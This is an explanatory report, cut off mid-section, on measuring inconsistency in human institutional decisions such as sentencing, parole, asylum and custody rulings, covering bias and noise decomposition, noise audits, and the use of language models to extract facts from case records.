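# Using language models to audit human institutional decisions for inconsistency

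## What an inconsistency audit measures

Courts, parole boards, employers, lenders and schools divide large numbers of similar cases among many decision-makers. An inconsistency audit measures how much the outcome of a case depends on who decides it. The auditor compares decisions on identical or similar cases, measures how much they vary and, in some designs, flags individual decisions for review.

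Inconsistency audits are decades old. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a survey in which interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in 1979 and had them sentence imaginary offenders. Researchers worked out the definitions and main measurements from human decisions and ordinary statistics, without language models. Language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, can go through thousands of transcripts or application files that no one has time to read side by side.

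In this report, the decision-maker is the judge, commissioner, recruiter, loan officer or marker under audit. The case record is the file on one decision, such as a transcript, judgment, application or marked script. The audit model reads or scores these records to check the decision-makers.

### Bias and noise

Bias is error that goes in one direction on average, for example against one group. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that deserve the same treatment. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article for business managers, explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased but not noisy. If someone steps on a scale twice and gets different readings, the scale is noisy.

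Measuring bias normally requires ground truth (the correct decision), which institutions seldom have. Loan officers wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and they almost never learn what happened to applicants they turned down. For a prison sentence, there may be no later event that could show what the right length was.

An auditor can measure noise without knowing which decisions were correct. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare the auditor to someone looking at a shooting target from behind, who can't see the bull's-eye and so can't tell whether a tight cluster of holes is on target, but can see the scatter as well as from the front. If one judge gives 2 years and another gives 6 on the same file, their sentences differ by four years whatever the right sentence was.

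Auditors can detect one kind of bias without knowing the correct decisions. In a counterfactual test, they change a single detail of a file, such as the person's gender, and check whether the decision differs. A consistent difference shows that the decisions favor one group over another, but the test can't determine which of the two decisions was right.

### Splitting the error into parts

Take each decision, subtract the correct one, square the result and average over all the decisions. The result is the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy in which large misses count for more than small ones. It splits in two:

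mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

System noise is the spread of different people's decisions on the same case, measured as a standard deviation. The mean squared error of those decisions equals squared bias plus squared noise. This is because each person's error is the group's average error, or bias, plus that person's distance from the group's average. Those distances average to zero, so the cross term vanishes when the squared errors are averaged. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the equation both trivial and extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. A cut in squared noise lowers total error by the same amount whatever the bias.

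System noise splits again, in a formula that *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on cancer radiotherapy, takes over from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some decision-makers are harsher on average than others, and pattern noise arises because they weigh the features of a case differently. An example with two judges and two cases can show both. The figures are years in prison.

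| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Case average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

System noise squared is 2, the average of the squared distances in the two cases. In Case 1, each judge is 2 years from the case average of 4, so the squared distance is 4. In Case 2, the judges agree, so the squared distance is 0.

Level noise depends only on the right-hand column. The judges' averages, 4 and 6, are each 1 year from the overall average of 5, so level noise squared is 1.

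Pattern noise is the variation that differences in the judges' average harshness don't explain. If Judge A were just a year more lenient than average and Judge B a year harsher, A would have given 3 and 5 years, and B would have given 5 and 7. A actually gave 2 and 6, and B gave 6 and 6. Each of the four sentences differs from the expected one by 1 year, so pattern noise squared is 1, and the two components add up to 2, as they should.

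Comparing averages can miss pattern noise. If Judge A gave 2 and 6 years in two cases and Judge B gave 6 and 2, both would average 4 years and level noise would be zero, but the judges would differ by four years in each case. Something similar happens in practice. In a 1974 study that the U.S. Sentencing Commission summarises, federal judges sentenced the same set of offenders from files based largely on 20 real cases. Some judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. In one case, the harshest and mildest sentences differed by more than 17 years.

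If the correct decisions were known, an auditor could also calculate bias, and the measured noise would not change. Suppose the correct sentences in the table were 3 and 5 years. The judges would then be 1 year too harsh on average, and the mean squared error would be 3, of which bias contributes 1 and noise 2. If the correct sentences were instead 2 and 8 years, the judges would be 2 years too harsh in Case 1 and 2 years too lenient in Case 2. The average error would be zero, but the mean squared error would rise to 6. For the equation to hold across several cases, an auditor has to square the bias in each case before averaging, because opposite biases would otherwise cancel.

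Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions on the same case at different times, caused by fatigue, mood or time pressure. *Precision in the Face of Noise* treats it as a subset of pattern noise, since a single round of decisions cannot separate it from a person's stable tendencies. In the table, Judge A may always be lenient in cases like Case 1, or may have been in a good mood that day. Telling these apart requires the same person to decide the same case twice without recognising it. People often contradict themselves in such tests. Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and software developers whose two time estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

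The meaning of "noise" varies between papers, which matters when comparing them. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses the term only for occasion noise and counts any persistent tendency of an individual decision-maker as bias.

### The classic noise audit

The most direct way to measure noise is to give many professionals the same cases. Kahneman and colleagues did this at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent roughly half a day assigning dollar values to two to four of these cases. Everyone worked on the same day so employees could not hear about the exercise in advance, and nobody knew the study was about reliability.

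The researchers then computed a noise index, the difference between two people's figures as a percentage of the average of the two. If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the index is 50%. Executives had predicted differences of 5% to 10%. Averaged over all pairs, the index was 48% in one firm and 60% in the other, and staff with five or more years in the job did no better.

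Clancy and colleagues did the same for sentencing, using a design that separates the components. Each judge sentenced sixteen invented offenders, each described by seven facts such as the offence, the criminal record and the amount of money involved. The main analysis covers 208 judges. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity, which is level noise, accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular features of a case.

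In the study by Clancy and colleagues, up to 55% of the variation in prison terms was noise. How much of that was pattern noise depends on what is counted. The interactions that the researchers could trace to a judge's response to a specific feature of the case made up 22.8% of the variance, barely more than the 21% for level noise. A slide presentation on the National Academies website calls pattern noise the biggest of the three types, but this narrower count only just supports that claim. Fines were far noisier than prison terms, and the characteristics of the case alone explained 4% of their variance. The study also defined instability within one judge over time (occasion noise) but did not measure it, so any occasion noise is mixed into the other figures.

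The standard criticism of such audits is that the cases are invented. Judges who get seven facts on a card, with no lawyers arguing and no defendant in the room, may disagree more than they would in court, or may not be paying attention. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided the second problem in a December 2025 study described by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. They used Poland's judicial examination, in which several hundred candidates spend six hours on one detailed case file with their careers at stake. For the same offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine, a spread that inattention can hardly explain. But because each candidate sentences only one offender, the exam measures system noise well but can't separate its components, such as harshness in general and harshness on this type of case.

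Very occasionally, an institution decides the same real cases twice. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same submissions to two separately staffed committees. According to figures Arbuzov collects, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021.

### Auditing real records

Ordinary institutions decide each case once, so each column of the table above would have one number and the rest of its cells would be blank. This is the basic difficulty of a record audit.

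Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out how much can be learned from such records. Suppose two judges draw cases at random from the same pool, and one approves a share p of them and the other a share q. The share of cases on which they would disagree is at least the difference between p and q, and at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller. The two rates alone can't narrow this range, so two judges who each approve half their cases might agree on every case or on none.

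Fischman tests the formula on the US Supreme Court, where the actual rate of disagreement is known because the justices all vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

Fischman studied 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants, each decided by a single judge, in the New York immigration court in 2003. Individual judges' approval rates ranged from 2% to 89%, and two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 26.6% and 51.7% of claims. The lower figure assumes that all the judges would rank the claims in the same order and differ only in how strong a claim must be for them to approve it. Disagreement about which claims are stronger, the yes-or-no counterpart of pattern noise,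 adds to that figure, but approval rates do not measure it.

Judges can approve the same share of cases and still disagree about many of them, which an audit of approval rates would not detect. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied refugee appeals in Canada's Federal Court, where a claimant must persuade first one judge and then another, so the second decision serves as a check on the first. Norris estimates that judges with the same approval rate would still disagree about 13% of claimants. Approvals are rare in that court, so these disagreements affect a large share of them. An equally strict colleague would have rejected an estimated 58% of the claims that the average judge approved.

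Fischman shows that sorting cases by the facts in their files before comparing judges can tighten the bounds and never loosens them. A record audit that sorts cases this way has five steps.

1. **Extract facts from the text.** The auditor turns every record into the same set of fields, such as offence, previous convictions, income or courses completed. The decision itself goes into a separate field, because text that gives the outcome away (label leakage) spoils any independent assessment of the case.
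2. **Define similar cases.** Someone has to say which facts ought to affect the outcome. That is a question of law or policy and more data will not answer it. The rule for including a case must also not depend on who decided it. Fischman kept asylum claims that applicants had abandoned or withdrawn, since applicants gave up more often when they drew a strict judge, and dropping those claims would have distorted the comparison.
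3. **Compare decisions.** The comparison can be between decision-makers with similar caseloads, or between one decision and the decisions in the files most like it.
4. **Flag departures.** A flag is a notice that a particular decision departs from what similar cases would suggest. Where to set the threshold depends on how many files people have time to reread.
5. **Have a person review the flagged decisions.**

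Suppose forty similar burglaries drew sentences of 10 to 16 months, and an audit flags one more that drew 36. A reviewer who opens that file may find that the burglar injured someone, which the extraction missed, or may find no reason for the longer sentence. Until someone checks, the flag shows only that the extracted facts do not explain the sentence. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report on US sentencing data, makes the same point about whole courts, saying that differences between judges do not in themselves prove unwarranted disparity, since judges need room to consider everything about a case.

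A record audit therefore measures noise plus the effect of any relevant facts missing from the record, so it can overstate noise. It can also understate noise, because decision-makers write part of the record. Fischman notes that some asylum judges are much more willing than others to believe an applicant's story. If the auditor treats "applicant not credible" as a fact and compares only applicants with the same entry, a sceptical judge looks consistent with the others, because the audit has used the judges' own disputed credibility findings to decide which cases are similar.

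### Three jobs for a language model

An audit can use a model as a reader, a predictor or a second judge, and this choice affects what a flag means.

Using a model as a reader, which only extracts facts, is the most modest use of a model and the easiest to defend. The model fills in the fields in step 1, and the rest of the analysis uses ordinary statistics. Its mistakes are mostly factual, so a person can check a sample of its entries against the files.

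A predictor learns from an institution's past decisions to estimate what it would normally decide on a given set of facts. A case is flagged when the predictor assigned a low probability to the actual outcome. Predictors need not be language models. *Statistical Precedent Allocating Judicial Attention* (2020) proposes that US circuit courts, which hear appeals, use statistical predictions from their own past decisions to locate likely errors and decide where to focus their judges' attention.

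A language model can act as a second judge, reading each file and reaching its own decision under the institution's rules. The auditor then counts the disagreements between the model and the original judge. This method comes closest to the classic noise audit because it adds a second decision on the same case. Kahneman and colleagues recommend simple formulas partly because a formula always returns the same output for the same input. A language model may not, and it can have biases of its own, so a disagreement between the model and the judge does not show which of them was wrong.

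### Consistency is not correctness

A parole board can be unjust even if its decisions contain no noise, meaning that all its commissioners would decide the same case the same way. For example, every commissioner might refuse every prisoner who needs an interpreter, whatever else is in the file. A predictor trained on the board's records would learn to expect these refusals and flag none of them. If a new commissioner judged these prisoners on their merits, the predictor would flag the new commissioner's grants of parole. A second judge might object to the refusals if it did not share the prejudice.

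Fischman gives a starker version. In it, two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they never disagree. A third judge then joins and decides every case correctly. The rate of disagreement between randomly chosen pairs of judges rises from zero to two-thirds, so an official who tracked only consistency would conclude that the court had got worse, even though its error rate had fallen from 100% to 67%.

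Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error than consistency is of correctness. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, unless the rules permit either answer. Fischman calculates from the New York asylum data that judges decided at least 20% of claims wrongly if every claim had one right answer, or at least 10% if the law permitted either answer in a fifth of them. For no judge to have erred, at least 84% of the claims must have had no single right answer. Noise therefore sets a minimum for the amount of error or arbitrary discretion, but it doesn't identify the bad decisions, and low noise doesn't mean there are few of them.

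This also limits what an institution gains by acting on a noise audit. The usual remedy is to average several people's judgments, which reduces some errors much more than others. In Arbuzov's model, if the biases of twelve evaluators correlate at 0.9 because they all trained alike, averaging their scores cuts occasion noise to 0.29 of one person's but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. A larger panel would leave the interpreter rule unchanged. To find that rule, an auditor has to compare otherwise similar files from prisoners with and without interpreters, and then someone has to decide whether anything justifies the difference in decisions.

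## Courts and parole boards: testing whether the outcome depends on who decides

To compare judges or parole commissioners from their records, an auditor needs the facts of each case and a reason to believe that the decision-makers were given similar cases. Language models help extract the facts, but whether the cases are similar depends on how the institution schedules them, however good the model is.

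*Project Recon* (Hong, 2023), a Stanford dissertation, addresses both problems using 35,105 California parole hearings held between 2007 and 2019. The candidates were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. At each hearing, two commissioners, one of whom presides, question the candidate, usually for more than an hour, and then grant or deny parole. Since a 2008 California Supreme Court ruling, the overriding question has been whether the candidate currently poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. Candidates who are denied parole wait three to fifteen years for their next hearing.

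### From transcripts to data

California's parole hearings produce almost no structured data, only transcripts averaging about 18,500 words. Hong's team obtained the transcripts through public records requests and went to court for more data, including the candidates' race.

Ten paid research assistants read a sample of the transcripts and recorded facts such as the offence, the candidate's education and the date of the last disciplinary write-up in prison. The team started with 118 possible facts, suggested by parole lawyers, former candidates and the board itself, among others, then dropped those on which readers often disagreed and those that hardly varied between hearings. The analysis uses 688 of the hand-labelled transcripts. Each transcript took at least forty minutes to read, so labelling the whole collection by hand would have taken more than 23,000 hours.

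Software extracted facts from the remaining transcripts in three ways. It parsed the title page for the date, the prison and the commissioners' names. For nine facts, such as whether the offence was first-degree murder, the team wrote small rules and trained a statistical model on labelled transcripts to weight them. One rule might check whether the phrase "first degree" occurs in the first ten turns. For education, job offers and the last write-up, where people's wording varied too much for such rules, the team used language models pretrained on general English text and then trained on parole hearings.

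These models were small by today's standards. The main one, which combined the RoBERTa and BigBird designs, could process at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), a fraction of a transcript. So hand-written rules selected the passages likely to contain the answer, and the model processed only those.

Hong reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true answers that it finds, with 1 being perfect. Extracting passages first raised the scores to between 0.83 and 0.89 on four facts for which earlier methods had scored only 0.41 to 0.63. Plain rules did slightly better than the language model on one of the four, a psychologist's rating of the candidate's risk. Most of the remaining errors came from misleading words nearby. In one hearing, the candidate described both his own schooling and his victim's, and the model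 returned the victim's.

In 15% to 50% of the model's apparent mistakes, depending on the fact being extracted, the model was right and the human label was wrong or the transcript was ambiguous. Hong considers an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.85 good enough for statistics over thousands of hearings. Hong also proposes picking out single decisions for reconsideration, but considers the score probably too low for that, because an extraction error can make an ordinary case look like an outlier.

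### Commissioners and lawyers

With the facts in a table, Hong ran logistic regressions, which estimate how much each fact shifts the odds of parole (the chance of a grant divided by the chance of a denial) when the others stay the same. One regression used only official data and the title pages. Given one hearing that ended in a grant and one that ended in a denial, it assigned the higher chance of parole to the grant 73% of the time. Adding the extracted facts raised this to 82%. A regression on the 688 hand-labelled hearings, which had more facts about far fewer people, reached 80%.

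Hong measured a presiding commissioner's leniency by the share of their previous hearings that had ended in a grant. This share was 4.8% at the 10th percentile and 34.4% at the 90th. These raw rates exaggerate the difference in leniency, because grants became more common over the period and some prisons hold candidates with worse records. With the other facts held constant, moving from a commissioner at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th multiplied the odds of parole by 2.8. A candidate with a 10% chance of parole before the stricter commissioner would have about a 24% chance before the more lenient one.

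Only the psychologist's risk rating mattered much more. Candidates rated "high" had odds of parole about 19 times lower than those rated "low". Good conduct mattered surprisingly little. Each additional year without a disciplinary write-up raised the odds by 2% in the full set of hearings and by 6% in the hand-labelled set. Part of the difference between these two estimates may be due to random errors in the data, which make a factor look less important than it is.

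Candidates who hired their own lawyer had about twice the odds of parole of other candidates, nearly all of whom had a board-appointed lawyer. Private lawyers also spoke almost twice as many words at the hearing. This is weaker evidence about lawyers than the other result is about commissioners, because candidates choose whether to hire a lawyer. Candidates with a job offer had twice the odds of hiring one, and in the hand-labelled set, those who maintained their innocence were much less likely to hire one. Families that can pay for a lawyer may also help in ways that don't appear in the transcripts, so some of the apparent benefit of a private lawyer may come from differences between the candidates.

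### What happens to the race coefficient

Hong's estimates for race depend heavily on which other variables the regression includes. The table shows the odds of parole relative to those of white candidates, where 1 means no difference.

| Regression | Black candidates | Latinx candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Official data and title pages only | 0.95 (not significant) | 1.14 |
| Extracted facts, including the full risk rating | 0.95 (not significant) | 0.91 |
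| Extracted facts, with only the unexplained part of the risk rating | 0.84 | 0.89 |

(Hong's text gives 0.55 for Latinx candidates, but the regression table has 0.91. The figure 0.55 appears in another table, for the odds of hiring a private lawyer.)

The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the psychologist's rating. Black candidates tended to get worse ratings than white candidates with similar records. The regression in the second row includes the full rating, so it compares Black and white candidates with the same rating, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. For the third row, Hong first predicted each candidate's rating from race and facts the psychologist could have known, then kept only the part of the rating that the prediction missed. The part of the rating associated with race now counts towards the race coefficient, and Black candidates' odds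 fall to 0.84 times those of white candidates, a statistically significant gap.

Which row is correct depends on the question. The full rating belongs in the regression for testing whether commissioners treat Black and white candidates with the same rating alike. But controlling for the rating hides any disparity introduced by the psychologist's assessment, so it gives an incomplete answer to whether Black candidates with similar records fare worse in the parole system as a whole. Credibility findings in asylum files raise the same problem.

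Even the third row leaves out any racial difference that comes from access to private lawyers, because it holds constant whether the candidate had one. Private lawyers appeared for 27% of white candidates but 18% of Black and Latinx candidates, and differences in the candidates' records do not account for that gap. Hong does not claim that race caused any of these decisions. The regressions show where in the process the differences appear, including the psychological assessment.

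### Reshuffling the hearings

A regression can control only for facts that someone recorded. Commissioners who look lenient might have drawn candidates who were more impressive in ways nobody recorded. Hong's second approach, a randomisation test, avoids this problem by using the schedule. It assumes that commissioners at the same prison in the same year all grant parole at the same rate, then checks whether chance alone could have produced their actual records.

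1. Sort the hearings into groups, each containing all the hearings at one prison in one year.
2. Within each group, deal the hearings out again at random among the commissioners who presided there that year. Each gets as many hearings as before, and every hearing keeps its real outcome.
3. Calculate the grant rate each commissioner would have had with these reshuffled hearings.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, which gives a range of grant rates that luck could produce for each commissioner.
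5. Compare each commissioner's real grant rate with that range.

Suppose two commissioners held 100 hearings at one prison in one year, 20 of which ended in a grant, and one of them presided over 40. If the hearings were assigned at random, that commissioner would have eight grants on average. The chance of having one or none would be only about 2 in 10,000, so a single grant would be hard to attribute to chance.

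Hong tested the 52 commissioners who had presided over at least 50 hearings. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of them would fall outside their range by chance even if all 52 decided alike. Hong therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 52 to about 5%. A commissioner counted as unusual only if their real rate lay beyond the most extreme 5 in 10,000 deals at either end. In the example above, one grant would fall outside this range but two would not. Fourteen of the 52 commissioners fell outside their range.

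This is the strongest evidence in the dissertation that the outcome of a hearing depends on who presides, and it hardly uses language technology. The test needs only the date, the prison, the commissioner and the outcome, which simple software can read from the first and last pages of a transcript. The other extracted facts matter for the regressions and for explaining why two commissioners differ.

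The other 38 commissioners may still disagree with each other. A commissioner with 60 hearings has a wide range, so only an extreme grant rate would fall outside it. If a commissioner was the only one presiding at a prison for a year, they get the same hearings back in every deal, so that year adds nothing to the test. Because the test compares only grant rates, it detects level noise but misses pattern noise.

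### How as-if random assignment can fail

The test works only if, within a prison and year, the strength of a case is unrelated to which commissioner hears it. Hong argues that a candidate with a hearing in June could as easily have had one in May, when a different commissioner was presiding at that prison. This assumption is called as-if random assignment. Cases were not actually assigned by lottery, so the assumption rests on how scheduling seems to work.

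The reshuffling treats all of a year's hearings at a prison as interchangeable, which could be wrong if something changed during the year. Before the 2008 ruling, for example, the board could deny parole because of the gravity of the crime alone. A commissioner who sat mostly in the months after the ruling could have a higher grant rate than one who sat mostly before it, even if both applied the law identically. The effect of the ruling would then look like a difference between the two commissioners.

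Assigning cases by type would also undermine the test. If schedulers gave one commissioner more of the hearings for people who had committed their crimes when young, that commissioner's cases would differ from a colleague's. Cases would also differ if candidates could postpone after learning who would preside, since well-advised candidates would avoid the strict commissioners. If the second commissioner on the panel was often the same strict deputy, the test would attribute the deputy's strictness to the presiding commissioner.

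An auditor can check for some of this by running the same reshuffle on a fact that was settled before the hearing, such as the psychologist's rating. If some commissioners have far more high-risk candidates than chance would explain, assignment was not random. Hong's regressions offer a rougher check. If lenient commissioners had drawn stronger candidates, adding the facts of the cases should have shrunk the apparent effect of the commissioner, but it didn't. Ten percentage points on a commissioner's past grant rate multiplied the odds of parole by 1.34 before the extracted facts were added and by 1.41 afterwards. (Odds ratios tend to grow a little when a regression gains good predictors, so the rise itself means little.) This suggests that the extracted facts don't explain the commissioner's effect, though differences between candidates that the data don't record still might.

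### From grant rates to agreement

US immigration courts look like an easier place to run such an audit, because clerks assign asylum cases to a court's judges at random. Earlier researchers relied on this random assignment. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that asylum grant rates for Chinese applicants had ranged from 9% to 81% among Los Angeles judges.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that such comparisons are unsafe even with random assignment. Judges serve in different years, when different people are applying, and two judges whose service never overlapped could not have drawn the same case. Some judges get more cases of certain kinds, such as those involving minors. People already facing removal can decide whether to apply for asylum after they learn who their judge is, so a strict judge may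 deter people with weak claims from applying.

Auerbach and Sobel therefore built a narrower comparison from government records of applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014. They kept only people who had applied before any judge was involved, and the final comparison covered about 92,000 cases in 16 courts. They compared each judge with colleagues in the same court who held first hearings on the same day and so could have been assigned the same case. More than a quarter of cases later moved to another judge, and they counted these under the first judge. They left out whether the applicant had a lawyer, because some applicants hired one only after the first hearing and the judge may have influenced that choice. They made their estimates with a statistical method that adds up many small decision trees, and they used no language model.

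They measure disparity as the difference between a judge's chance of granting a case and a colleague's chance of granting the same case, averaged over the judge's caseload. Because positive and negative differences can cancel, they also report the average size of the differences, ignoring direction. Suppose a judge grants 80% of claims from one country and 20% from another, while colleagues grant half of each. If the judge hears equal numbers from both, the first average is zero and the second is 30 percentage points. The second average can detect pattern noise that a comparison of grant rates would miss, as long as the noise varies with facts in the data.

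Agreement is the chance that two judges would decide the same case the same way. If one judge would grant a case with probability p and the other with probability q, then

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the two decisions tend to go together for reasons the data do not show. Grant rates alone leave c unknown, which is why Fischman could give only a range for disagreement.

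Auerbach and Sobel narrow the range by assuming that if evidence missing from the data, such as how convincing an applicant's testimony was, makes one judge more likely to grant a claim, it doesn't make another judge less likely to. This means c cannot be negative. Without this assumption, average agreement across the 16 courts must lie between 62.7% and 88.4%, and the assumption raises the lower bound to 73%. For their preferred estimate of 78.2%, they assume that the missing evidence aligns judges' decisions about as much as the recorded facts do. They conclude that earlier accusations of widespread partiality were largely unsubstantiated.

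The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. At 78.2% agreement, the choice of judge would still change the result in more than one case in five. The assumption about missing evidence also rules out some of the pattern noise an audit is meant to detect. For example, the same evidence can push two judges in opposite directions if one finds a certain kind of story persuasive and the other finds it suspicious.

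High agreement can also come from a low grant rate. The main Los Angeles court granted only 8.8% of the claims in this study. Two judges who each granted 8.8% of claims by lottery would agree about 84% of the time, nearly always on refusals, yet a claim that one granted would have less than a 9% chance with the other. Auerbach and Sobel choose not to correct agreement for chance because they doubt that two judges looking at the same file ever decide independently. Their argument is reasonable, but without the correction, their agreement figures for strict courts show little about why the few successful applicants succeeded.

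New York, which heard about a third of all the cases and granted 55.8% of them, still looks inconsistent. Judges there differed from their colleagues by an average of 21 percentage points on the same case, compared with 5.8 in Los Angeles. Of the 20 busiest judges, three granted asylum at least 22 points less often than the court as a whole, and four at least 22 points more often. After Auerbach and Sobel adjusted for the cases, only one of those seven looked less unusual, so the crude comparison of grant rates was mostly right about New York's outliers. It was more misleading in Washington, where the grant rate was about a third. Judges deciding at random at that rate would agree 55% of the time, but the adjusted figure for agreement is at least 69% under any assumption.

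### Predicting the outcome with and without the judge

If judges all applied the law the same way, a model trained on everyone's decisions should predict any one judge's decisions as well as a model trained on that judge alone. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested this on French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but doesn't say how to weigh them, which leaves a lot of room for personal judgement.

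Zambrano collected 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases decided between 2007 and 2017. Large language models extracted a set of facts from each decision, and standard prediction methods then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Some predictors were trained on a single judge's past rulings, while a general one was trained on the pooled rulings of many judges, with 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model. Models trained on one judge also did worse on other judges' cases.

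The ten-point gain from far less data probably overstates how much the judge's identity matters. The 92.85% is the score of the best of many single-judge models, so it is partly luck. The models were also tested on different cases. Overall, 67% of children went to live with their mothers, but the share was 74% in Montpellier and 60.5% in Agen. A model trained on one judge's rulings learns the local pattern as well as the judge's habits, and if nearly all the rulings go one way, it can score well without learning much about the judge. The French data has no equivalent of the California comparison of commissioners at the same prison in the same year, so a failure to predict another judge's rulings could reflect a different region with different families.

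Siblings can also distort the test, because many cases involve several children who often receive the same arrangement. A fair test has to keep each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. A cleaner estimate of the judge's effect would come from using one model to predict the same cases with and without the judge's identity, among judges of the same court. Until someone runs that comparison, Zambrano's result is good evidence that rulings follow patterns specific to a judge or court, but weaker evidence that the judge is the cause.

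### How well models read court records now

Most of these audits depend on extracting facts from documents, which until recently was the slowest part. *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of jury selection in Mississippi for which seven journalists spent almost a year turning the files of about 305 trials into data. They found that prosecutors had rejected Black jurors at 4.5 times the rate of white jurors. Some of the evidence was in handwritten notes on the lists of jurors. A language model can shorten the reading, but much of the labour was visiting courthouses, pulling files and scanning them, which people would still have to do.

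Where courts put their records online, language models have made new audits affordable. Sean Rehaag, a Canadian law professor, used GPT-3, an early large language model, to study requests for stays of removal, which are orders that put a deportation on hold. An immigration lawyer's review, excerpted in Practice Source's *SLAW Article*, quotes the method. Rehaag collected ten years of Federal Court dockets, the running logs of each case. Language models classified the docket entries and extracted information from them, and further rules combined the entries into one result per case. Rehaag verified the data before analysing them. Docket entries are short, so they are easier for a model to read than parole transcripts.

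Winnipeg had the lowest grant rate in Canada, at 16.2%. A difference between cities is weak evidence of inconsistency because each city may receive different cases, which is why Auerbach and Sobel refuse to compare courts. Statistics like these already affect cases, however. The lawyer who wrote the review had used Rehaag's research to get a judge to withdraw from one.

Recent progress is clearest in work on the US courts of appeals. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used a language model to code about 440,000 published opinions from 1892 to 2025. The model, Qwen3-235B, was released by Alibaba in 2025 for anyone to download. It could process almost every opinion whole and needed no training on labelled examples. The run took a week and cost about $3,000. The researchers estimate that one person would need more than a century to code the same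 opinions by hand.

The hardest thing to code was whether a decision was liberal or conservative. In 2020, Hausladen, Schubert and Ash used older classifiers trained on hand-coded opinions and matched human coders 62% of the time. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec later matched them 82% of the time on the same task.

Part of the gain came from changing what the model was asked. Models gave inconsistent answers when asked directly whether a result was liberal. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation and loses, for example, either answer sounds plausible. The researchers instead had the model record what the case was about, whose interest was at stake, whether that party had brought the appeal and how the court ruled. An ordinary program then looked up the answer in the rules that human coders use to label cases. In a federal tax case, those rules count a win for the taxpayer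 as conservative, whoever the taxpayer is. The same approach suits an inconsistency audit that uses the model only to read decisions, not to judge them.

The model's accuracy varied widely between facts. It matched the human coders on the winning side in 93% of cases and on the broad subject in 90%. It matched them on the detailed subject, which has more than 200 categories, in only 54% of cases, and on which court the appeal had come from in 56%. The human codes also contain errors, so the researchers compared both sets of codes with the federal courts' administrative data. On how the case ended, the model agreed with those data 88.9% of the time and the human coders 88.3%. On the subject of appeals from government agencies, the model agreed 57% of the time and the human coders 83%, largely because the model classified cases by the underlying claim and the official data by the type of regulation.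 An auditor therefore has to check accuracy separately for each fact, because a good average could hide a high error rate in the fact used to decide which cases count as similar.

These figures are not directly comparable with Hong's, because a published opinion is an organised document in which a judge sets out the facts, whereas a parole transcript is a long conversation with interruptions and corrections. But Hong's team needed hand-written rules to shorten transcripts mostly because of the limits of small models, and such rules are much less necessary with models that can read a whole transcript.

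Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec used the new data to study how judges influence each other. Three judges normally hear an appeal, and their assignment to panels is effectively random within a region and year, the same kind of assumption Hong makes about prisons. The researchers counted a vote as partisan if a judge appointed by a Democratic president voted for a liberal result, or a Republican appointee for a conservative one. When presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges, 56.6% of votes were partisan (50% would mean no connection with party). The researchers also compared each judge's votes across different panels, and found that the rate fell by 2.3 percentage points when the judge was in the majority on a mixed panel and by 4.8 points when the judge was outnumbered. Before about 1960, the make-up of the panel made essentially no difference. Coding errors probably blur these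 estimates, since the model disagrees with human coders on nearly a fifth of opinions. Even so, the result in these courts depends on both a judge's own leanings and the other judges on the panel, and an audit that scored judges one at a time would miss the effect of their colleagues.

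## Flagging individual decisions for a second look

Proof that a parole commissioner is unusually strict does little to help a prisoner the commissioner turned down, because many of the refusals may have been sound. To find the decisions worth rereading, an auditor needs to estimate the expected outcome of each case and measure how far the actual decision departs from it.

### Nearest neighbours and prediction gaps

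One method compares a case with its nearest neighbours, the past cases most like it. Software turns each case record into a list of numbers, such as age, years served and previous convictions, and calculates the distance between two cases a and b:

distance² = w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + …

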